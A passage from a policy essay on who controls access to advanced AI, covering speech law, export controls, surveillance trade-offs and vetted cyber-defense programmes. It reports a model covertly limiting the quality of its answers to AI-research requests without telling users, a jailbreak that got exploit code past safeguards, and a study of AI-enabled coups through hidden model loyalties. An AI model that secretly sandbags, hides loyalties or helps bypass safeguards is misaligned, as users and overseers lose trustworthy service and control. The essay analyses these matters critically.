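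In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026), and in early December the Court had not yet said whether it would hear the case.

### The legal status of weights

No appeals court seems to have ruled on model weights. Rozenshtein argues that people have no general right to distribute them, because weights are mainly instructions for a machine. He prints the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but the weights are a list of numbers that, like object code, even a skilled engineer can't interpret.

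Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. The first is that a ban on weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game even though nobody reads its object code. But he says most people use hosted models, so they don't need the weights. This answer is weaker for someone who wants to keep her questions private, because a hosted model doesn't offer the same privacy as running the model herself. The second exception is for people who publish weights as a protest, for example against AI regulation. The government could still win such a case if its rule passed a version of intermediate scrutiny.

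Researchers do learn from weights by analysing them with other programs. Rozenshtein acknowledges this but doesn't consider it the primary use of weights. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the purpose of a release could decide the case. A university that publishes weights so that other scientists can study how a model stores facts would have a better claim than a company that publishes the same file for customers to run.

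Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, though it probably protects algorithms and the text people create with language models. They think courts would probably accept a licensing system for releasing models even if models are speech, because the procedure can include safeguards for developers. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder, because courts would presume it unconstitutional unless the government showed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. Their doubts about secrecy are more persuasive because they favour strong restrictions. If they are right, the law protects research findings more than the finished model a volunteer wants to run, and those findings would help Alexander's Dr. Amoral most.

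Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), which opposes limits, argues that the First Amendment constrains the government's power to limit both the publication and the use of open models. Some supporters of open models have no obvious product to sell. One is the campaign group Fight for the Future, which does not admire Zuckerberg but agrees with him that open-source AI is important, according to Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026).

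Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that courts should apply their most demanding test to rules aimed at language models. Strict scrutiny requires the government to show a compelling interest and restrict as little speech as possible to serve it. Paradis starts from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court indicated that free speech covers social media companies' decisions about what to show their users. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, extends this to AI companies' choices about training data and safeguards. He adds that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. That argument avoids Rozenshtein's main objection, because people can read a model's answers even if they can't read its weights.

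Courts have been cautious about treating those answers as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a chatbot company asked a judge to dismiss a lawsuit on free-speech grounds. In May 2025 the judge wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, according to the unsigned web page *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*. She drew on Justice Barrett's concern in *Moody* that technology can weaken the connection between an automated decision and a person's choice of which ideas to express.

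One possible reply is that a company's values shape everything its model writes. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Özden (2026) compares Anthropic's training of Claude, for which employees write a "constitution" of values, with the wedding websites in *303 Creative*. The Supreme Court treated the websites as "pure speech" because a designer would fill them with original words and images. But the designer would know the contents of each website, whereas Anthropic's employees never see most of Claude's answers, so the comparison fits the constitution better than it fits a particular answer.

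Barthold's argument about safeguards would protect users from government censorship but not from censorship by the company. If a company has a constitutional right to decide what its model refuses, a law requiring it to answer more questions could violate that right.

Anthropic won a free-speech case in August 2026, but the ruling doesn't settle which civil liberties access limits restrict. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that the judge found the government had retaliated against the company for disagreeing with it. That finding concerned the company's public statements, not the status of its models.

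Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. One model is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which requires film censors to decide quickly and, if they want to stop a film, to go to court promptly and prove their case there. Similar rules for AI would burden the government little if weights turn out not to be speech, and they would protect developers from officials who never answer their applications.

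### What the encryption controls can teach

The export rules that Bernstein fought are the closest historical comparison to limits on open-weight models. Americans could use strong encryption at home, but putting it on the internet counted as exporting it. Companies therefore sold weaker versions abroad. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could exploit the weakened keys, which some websites still accepted. People abroad obtained strong encryption anyway. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in a book, which the rules allowed them to export, and scanned it back into a computer in Europe. The government dropped most of the controls by 2000.

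Some of this applies well to AI. A rule that applies to one country's developers does little to stop foreign ones, and Chinese companies already publish capable models. Honest people bear much of the burden, as Baloo argues, and a weakness introduced for foreigners can harm everyone.

But encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It can hide a criminal's messages from the police, yet it doesn't break into anyone's computer or weaken anyone else's encryption. An AI model that can write code for a cyberattack poses a more direct danger.

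Encryption software was also much easier to make, since a single student could write Snuffle, while training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips. That gives governments a point of control they lacked in the 1990s. A large model is also too big to export as a printed book, because 100 billion weights at 1,000 to a page would fill 100 million pages. But once a company puts the weights online, they are as easy to copy as PGP. The history of encryption controls is therefore good evidence against trying to recall a published model, but weaker evidence about limiting access to a model that stays on the company's servers.

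### The right to compute

Some American politicians want to protect the use of computers directly, without having to prove that code is speech. Montana became the first state with a "right to compute" law in April 2025. Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* quotes the law's guarantee of "a fundamental right to own and make use of technological tools", including computing power. The preamble of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* bases this right on property as well as free expression, but also mentions concerns that some uses of powerful computers could endanger public health and safety.

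MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that the law's safety provision requires only a risk management policy, while an earlier version dealt with shutting down AI systems that control critical infrastructure.

Other states have been less ambitious or less successful. Arizona's law, aimed mostly at cryptocurrency miners, only stops local governments from restricting computing in people's homes. New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional amendment in January 2026 (LegiScan, *NH CACR6*, 2025). A later state bill would have banned restrictions on owning or lawfully using computing resources unless the state had a compelling interest, but it didn't become law either (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026).

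These laws would do little for someone who has lost access to a frontier model. A state can't overrule a federal export order, and a right to use your own computer doesn't oblige a company to let you use its model. Montana's law matters more for a resident who already has an open-weight model. If the state tried to make her register her computer or stop running the model for lawful purposes, she would have a defence that doesn't depend on whether weights are speech.

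### Legality, necessity and proportionality

Human-rights law offers a more general way to judge access limits. A government may restrict free expression or privacy only if the restriction passes a test with these parts:

- Legality: a public law sets out the restriction clearly enough that people know what it forbids and officials can't apply it as they please.
- Necessity: the restriction serves a legitimate aim, such as public safety, and no gentler measure would achieve it as well.
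- Proportionality: the benefit is large enough to justify the burden.

Suppose a law requires providers to check a user's identity before a model will write working attacks on software. Everyone can still use the model anonymously to find and repair flaws.

This measure can pass the legality test if the law defines the blocked functions precisely. The Third Circuit rejected a claim that New Jersey's gun law was too vague, because the law specified the kind of file it covered and what the file had to be able to do. People could not tell from a law against "dangerous AI" which functions it blocked.

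Whether the check is necessary depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. While hosted models are much better at attacks than open-weight ones, the check keeps a valuable capability from criminals. Monitoring anonymous accounts would be less intrusive, but criminals can open new accounts when the provider closes their old ones. Once an open-weight model catches up, the check still burdens honest users but stops hardly any criminals. The law should therefore expire after a year or so unless the government can show that it still works.

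Suppose a model has 50 million users, 200,000 of them want its attack functions, and 200 of those are criminals. If an identity check for those functions stops half of the criminals, 2,000 people have to identify themselves for each criminal it stops. That burden seems reasonable if the attacks would be serious and the provider keeps copies of the identity documents only as long as it needs them.

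Suppose a government scans everything all 50 million users write. Its software catches 90% of the 200 criminals among them but also flags one honest user in a thousand each year. It would catch 180 criminals and wrongly flag about 50,000 other people, so only about one flagged user in 280 would be a criminal. The government would have scanned the conversations of about 278,000 people for each criminal caught.

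Monitoring of this kind fails the necessity test if the identity check would prevent most of the same harm. Criminals could also avoid it by running open-weight models on their own computers, so universal monitoring would have to extend into people's homes. A clear law could satisfy the legality requirement, but the burden would be out of proportion to ordinary crime however the law was worded.

The answer could change if the stakes were far higher. If each of those 180 criminals were about to kill a million people, many people who now reject universal monitoring would accept it.

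### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom considers such a case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. If one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, that world would contain about 800 such people.

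The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this term for a world where states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no authority can make all states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

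If very destructive bombs were easy to make, governments might have to catch every bomb-maker in advance for society to survive. Bostrom describes an extreme form of surveillance for this purpose, in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI scans the recordings and alerts an officer if someone seems to be making a weapon. He doesn't claim that the world is already this dangerous or recommend building the system now, and he recognises that a tyrant could misuse it.

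The argument justifies surveillance only if a technology is cheap, easy to hide and almost impossible to defend against. If people can't change any of those facts, strong privacy may be incompatible with survival. But most dangerous technologies can be controlled at some stage or defended against. For example, a government can require DNA sellers to screen orders without learning what most people do at home, and air filters can reduce the damage from an airborne pathogen without identifying anyone.

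Building frontier AI also still depends on equipment that is hard to hide. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban on developing frontier AI needn't be particularly invasive today, because development takes an extraordinary number of specialised chips. Inspectors could visit data centres without checking people's laptops. The page warns that in ten years a laptop might be enough. Limiting a few companies now could therefore prevent the need for much more intrusive limits on everyone later.

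This is a serious argument for acting early, but it understates what people would have to give up. To keep laptops from becoming powerful enough, governments would have to restrict improvements in chips and research into algorithms. Inspecting data centres hardly affects ordinary people's speech, but Mark and Scher consider a ban on scientists sharing better algorithms the hardest policy to defend in court. An early ban on building new systems also wouldn't address the misuse of published models, which takes far less equipment than developing them, so inspectors who visit only large data centres might never find the people responsible.

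### Bengio's reply to the Big Brother objection

In question 18 of Bengio's FAQ, an objector worries that fear of extinction could help authoritarian governments install a "Big Brother" society, with software watching every keyboard and cameras around people's necks, much like Bostrom's device. The objector considers extinction very unlikely or too uncertain, so he thinks such measures could do more harm than the risk they are meant to prevent.

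Bengio agrees that people must work hard to avoid this. He thinks reducing the danger from AI requires democracy and human rights, because an authoritarian government cares first about its own power and has nobody to correct its mistakes. Its leaders might convince themselves, for example, that an AI accident would spare them. He also points out that societies already trade some freedom and privacy for safety. Most countries regulate weapons, governments monitor large flows of money, and scientists face limits on human cloning, yet democracies do this without becoming police states.

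Examples such as gun licences and checks on bank transfers show that a free society can monitor particular dangerous activities. They support checks on large data centres or on a model's hacking functions much better than they support monitoring everybody's conversations. A gun licence doesn't record what its owner thinks, and a bank transfer reveals less than a question to an AI about a symptom or a political protest.

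One of Bengio's proposals goes further than his examples by requiring people to register in person for any internet account that gives its user "agency", meaning the power to act. He wants to stop machines from posing as people, but the rule could end anonymity for dissidents and whistleblowers, depending on how broadly governments defined such accounts.

Monitoring can also spread without a new decision. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s. The threshold stayed the same while prices rose more than sevenfold, so banks came to report much smaller transactions in real terms. A fixed limit on computing power would likewise cover more ordinary computing as computers became faster. Legislators could prevent this by making the limit rise automatically or expire unless they renew it.

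Even someone who cares only about liberty may have a reason to accept some limits, because a major attack could lead to harsher ones. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, within 45 days of the September 11 attacks. After a deadly attack with AI, frightened voters might accept monitoring they would reject today, and legislators would have little time to apply the proportionality test.

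The strength of this argument depends on how burdensome a crackdown would be and how much a modest limit would reduce its likelihood. If the crackdown would be twenty times as burdensome as the limit and last equally long, the limit is justified on liberty grounds alone only if it lowers the chance of the crackdown by at least five percentage points. An identity check that criminals can easily avoid wouldn't do that. Universal monitoring might prevent more attacks, but it would impose much of the crackdown in advance, and a government that already had such a system could expand it after the next attack.

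## Who controls access, and what stops the abuse of that power?

Every check, block or ban requires a gatekeeper, a company or government body that decides who gets access. A gatekeeper that can turn away criminals can also turn away competitors, critics or foreigners. It also keeps its own access, so tighter limits put it further ahead of everyone else.

Bengio, who favours limits, warned of this danger in 2023. He wrote that if only a few laboratories are allowed to work on the most dangerous systems, the people who control those laboratories "may wield dangerously excessive power". He gave licensing and restrictions on open release as examples of rules that could have this effect.

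### Exclusive access and coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a very small group could use advanced AI to seize a state, even an established democracy. Today a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI that outperforms the best human experts could replace them. A head of state might fill the army and the ministries with systems that obey only him. A company's leader might build a hidden loyalty into a model, which would pass it on to the models it helps to develop. Or a few people might keep the strongest systems for themselves, a danger that access limits can make worse.

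Suppose one company's AI becomes better at AI research than its human staff. The company pulls ahead of its competitors, and its chief executive restricts the newest model to a handful of people, citing security. Davidson and colleagues think a leading company could run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level AI by 2030. Those few people could use the copies to design weapons without employees who might alert the public, to hack the army's robots, or to find weak points in the constitution. They might not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces couldn't intervene.

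Davidson and colleagues assume AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, and they make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. But METR found that Anthropic had internal models better than any the public could use, which is already a mild form of exclusive access. A leader planning a coup could give the same security reasons for secrecy as an honest leader, so outsiders would struggle to recognise the abuse.

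A diversity of AI systems can therefore help people check those who hold power, as well as stop criminals and rogue AI. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their strongest systems with several independent parties, and governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier. Developers could share a model without publishing its weights, for example by giving vetted access to a legislature's investigators or an outside auditor. These inspectors would need a model about as good as the developer's own, because a hidden loyalty is hardest to find when the inspectors' technology is far behind. Buying from several suppliers keeps one disloyal system from controlling every weapon, but it also gives more companies an opportunity to build a disloyal system.

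Bengio would spread his network of defensive laboratories over several democracies, so that if one country's democracy collapsed, the others would have AI of comparable power. The laboratories would be independent non-profits with mostly public funding, and their rules would forbid them to seek military or economic dominance. He recognises that governments may attach conditions to their money. Governments can also interfere directly. In June 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from an American company's best models with one letter, and a similar letter could stop an American laboratory from sharing its work with the rest of the network.

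### Two gatekeepers in one week

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. In the accompanying technical document, called a system card, the company disclosed that Claude would detect "requests targeting frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced language models) and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. The restriction covered more than attempts to copy Fable 5. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

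Anthropic reversed the policy within days. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it explained that it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore takes longer to make robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner. Anthropic called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It said it would now tell users whenever it passed a flagged request to the weaker Opus 4.8, and give a reason to developers who use the model through their own software. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

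Whatever Anthropic intended, a company that gives AI researchers worse answers hinders people who might build a competing model or find faults in its own. Users could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy, and the disclosure was easy to miss.

The second gatekeeper, the US government, acted on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, required it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person was. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter, carried by News Times (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had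 no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic inferred the reason from what officials told it and from a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and it identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly discussed the matter with US officials (ITPro, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*).

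Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. If so, Fable 5 added almost no risk with this technique, and the order deprived attackers of almost nothing. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and officials may have had evidence they didn't share.

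### The effect on defenders and allies

The models were off for 19 days, although press reports often say two weeks. Based on AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag, the shutdown used up between a tenth and a sixth of the time defenders had with the better models. Homeland Security News Wire describes widespread uncertainty in the cybersecurity market because companies could no longer count on the tools.

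Ordinary customers also had to act quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to trace every internal tool that might call one of the models, even indirectly, in case foreign employees used it. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports Legion's claim that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive.

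The order made no exception for allies, and the government relaxed it for domestic organisations first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. At the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating access for the foreign members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders.

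### Is using a model an export?

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives some factual basis for that worry. But the regulation concerns specific countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for applying it to every foreign person.

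A more basic difficulty is that people who use Fable 5 receive only answers to their questions, while the model's weights and source code stay with Anthropic. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none.

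Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best reply, that foreign companies can copy a model by distillation. The export rules treat showing controlled source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to her country, because it reveals the technology. But they don't treat showing her object code that way, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously work back from it to something like the source. By that comparison, a model's answer isn't an export merely because someone could use its answers to copy the model. The argument is strongest for foreigners living in America, where the government's case depends entirely on this rule.

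No court has settled the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms that Legion, the firm's client, dropped its suit once access returned. In a letter reproduced in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives had asked Lutnick for his evidence, his criteria and the name of whoever could restore access. They also asked whether he had followed the statute's process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A court may never rule on a short order, because access may return first, and the government can then claim the same power again.

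### The terms on which access returned

The more dangerous model came back first. The letter of 26 June changed nothing for Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards (Fortune, 2026). This order makes sense if the government trusts checks on users more than checks on requests, but it left the general public with neither model until Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, the day after officials lifted the controls.

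By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming work. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious weaknesses, staff to work with official testers, and computing power for official research. Some of this extended existing cooperation, and much of it may be useful. But Anthropic made the promises while its best products were off the market, and the public can't tell which were conditions for getting them back. Lutnick's summary was that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

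The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after disputes over issues including the use of its AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned before the June order that government influence over who gets new models could become a weapon against companies "that have any sort of conflict with the administration". The August ruling that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic doesn't prove that the June order had the same motive, and Amazon's report offers another explanation. But a government can't easily show that its motive was proper if it gives no reasons.

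### A voluntary system that resembles licensing

Londoño was commenting on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order created a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. A developer submits a model, and agencies measure its hacking ability with a classified test. If the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates the model a "covered frontier model", the government gets access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. The developer and the government can then choose those partners together. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that the final order has no criteria for choosing partners.

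Formally, developers can decline to take part. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Yet the title of an October article by Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto AI model licensing system". After 12 June, any developer that declined knew what the Commerce Department might do. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, and it gave officials the partners' names. OpenAI called this a "short-term step".

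Most of the framework remained secret. In early August, De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House intended to keep it that way. About 100 organisations had approved access, but nobody had published the rules for joining them. It was also unclear when the 30 days begin, what justifies extending them, and what happens when they run out. The administration had reportedly told CAISI, its testing centre, to stop publishing its model assessments.

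By mid-October the government still hadn't released the framework. According to Conner, it is an open question which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could matter a great deal to allies. Britain's AISI tested Astra before its release, and it couldn't do such work if American companies couldn't share unreleased models.

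Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test would show attackers which abilities officials fear most. But De Mooy observes that export rules have long combined public thresholds with classified methods. A company selling encryption software could look up the key length that required a licence without learning how the government broke codes. Rules for AI could similarly name the abilities that trigger a review. Computing power is easier to measure, but she considers it only a rough screen, because further training can make a model more dangerous with very little additional computing power.

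Critics disagree about how far the government should go. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thinks the order contains the beginnings of a workable system but should have been mandatory. A statute could answer both objections, because it would bind every developer and give courts a text against which to judge officials' actions. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

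The framework still allows some advanced models to reach the public. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen for general use. The releases don't show what the government asked for in return for allowing them.

### Open weights in late 2026

An open-weight model has no gatekeeper once people have downloaded it, so American policy on open weights affects how much power gatekeepers have. In late 2026, American companies can still publish weights.

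The pressure for restrictions is mostly about Chinese models. In August the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) summarised five CAISI reports on them since January 2025. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all. CNAS also objects to the Chinese models' political slant and their use by China's military. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems and the companies that already act as gatekeepers. In R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, the main question is whether limiting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily. The answer changes over time because open models keep catching up.

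On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, emphasising benefits such as lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Support from software companies that build on these models is unsurprising, since they gain directly from low prices, but they also have the most to lose if a single supplier can cut them off.

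Beijing, like Washington, could restrict access to open models. In July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026) discusses a Chinese proposal that October for export controls, which may signal a shift in Beijing's long support for open models. Neither government can recall a model that people have saved, but saved models become a weaker check on the gatekeepers' power as closed models improve. Open weights therefore limit that power only while somebody keeps publishing good ones.

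### Safeguards on the gatekeeper

The methods long used to restrain officials who grant permits can also apply to AI access. The table compares how far three of the 2026 arrangements used them.

| Safeguard | June export order | Federal framework | Anthropic's own limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | No | No public test threshold or rules for choosing partners | In part: it describes the kinds of request it blocks |
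| Reasons for a refusal | None in the letter, some evidence given orally | No known duty to give any | A notice when Fable 5 blocks a request |
| Appeal | A licence application to the same department, or a lawsuit | None known | No independent appeal known |
| Outside audit | No prior review by other agencies | None in public | Outside teams test whether safeguards are too weak |
| Expiry date | None | 30 days, with no public rule on extensions | None |
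| More than one gatekeeper | Other companies' models stayed available | The NSA director alone designates covered models | Users can try a competitor |

The other safeguards depend most on decisions being explained, because nobody can appeal a decision without knowing the reasons for it. De Mooy proposes a written explanation, with only narrow omissions for national security, and an appeal to an authority other than the one that made the decision. In June, Anthropic could only ask the Commerce Department to reconsider its own decision.

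She would also allow a model's release by default when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its grounds. This reverses Bengio's rule that a system stays restricted until someone shows it to be safe. Release by default seems right for a model whose worst likely effect is more break-ins, since officials could otherwise block it forever by doing nothing. But it would be reckless to release a model that might help someone start a pandemic because an agency missed a deadline. The restriction on such a model could continue, but a court should have to renew it.

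Audits need to check how a company grants access as well as whether its safeguards work. Before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours looking for ways around its safeguards. That work shows whether dangerous requests get through, but not whether the company wrongly refuses volunteers or favours its business partners. An auditor could check this by sending in matched applications that differ only in the applicant's nationality or employer. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that the development and release of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Such audits would also have to cover what a company does with its internal models, or they would miss the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues.

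Having several gatekeepers protects honest users best when a single approval is enough. Suppose each gatekeeper, independently of the others, wrongly refuses 20% of legitimate defenders and wrongly admits 5% of attackers. If everyone applies to three gatekeepers, only 0.8% of defenders are refused by all three, but about 14% of attackers are admitted by at least one.

If the government must also approve each person, and makes errors at the same rates, fewer than 1% of attackers get in, but about 21% of defenders are left without access, slightly more than with one gatekeeper. If officials refuse someone out of spite, none of the three companies can give them access. The number of companies is therefore a poor measure of how well people are protected from abuse. In late June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI competed with each other and ran separate vetting programmes, but both needed the same government's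 agreement on who could use their newest models.

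## Can access be limited without disarming defenders or the public?

Anthropic and OpenAI built their vetting programmes on different ideas of who counts as a defender. Anthropic picked organisations that look after the software most people depend on, while OpenAI tried to check the identity of anyone who does security work. Both programmes have run long enough to give some idea of what vetted access achieves and whom it misses.

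### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, from over 15 countries and fields such as power, water and health care. An attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most of them. Partners also have to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

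This rule favours large organisations. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, so 200 partners are at most about one in a thousand of those who will need them. A volunteer outside the consortium may get a report of a flaw in her code, but not access to the model that found it.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total. Epoch AI (2026) provides some indirect evidence by counting the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations, including several of the partners, published each month. The monthly record before Mythos was about 490, and the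 count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Companies usually publish a flaw in their own product when they have a fix ready, so they were probably fixing far more flaws than before. But Epoch warns that some of the rise may come from greater interest in looking for flaws.

Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scans this software itself, has outside security firms check many of the findings, and reports flaws to the maintainers. The table compares two counts. Coopersmith (2026) passed the first on to a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published the second in November.

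| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent them nothing more. Their actual pace is probably somewhat better, because they fix some flaws without announcing it and many reports are recent. But more reports are on the way, since the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November and only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings directly, without the same independent check. Some maintainers had already asked it to slow down.

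Independent reviewers have doubts about the numbers. In June the security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. Anthropic has since published more. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the headline figures on Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed ledger. The dashboard listed 421 patches, but the ledger showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Eighteen of the flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data on software flaws, but anyone can repeat his comparison.

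In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less powerful but publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times the open-source total in November. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually have to go through volunteers. The comparison is rough because the severity of the 2,100 flaws is unclear. Still, it suggests that giving a good model to people who can change the code may fix more flaws than giving the best model to people who can only report them.

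### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot with an identity check for individuals, an invitation-only tier for people who needed more permissive models, and $10 million in credits. OpenAI expected many models with strong hacking skills to become widely available soon, including open-weight ones, and wanted defenders to have its best tools first. By April it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that no company should decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and OpenAI wants to decide access mostly through objective criteria and automatic checks. Later in April it opened the programme to vetted agencies at every level of American government. CNN's Gold, in *OpenAI wants to put its most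 powerful model at all levels*, contrasts this with Anthropic's tightly controlled consortium.

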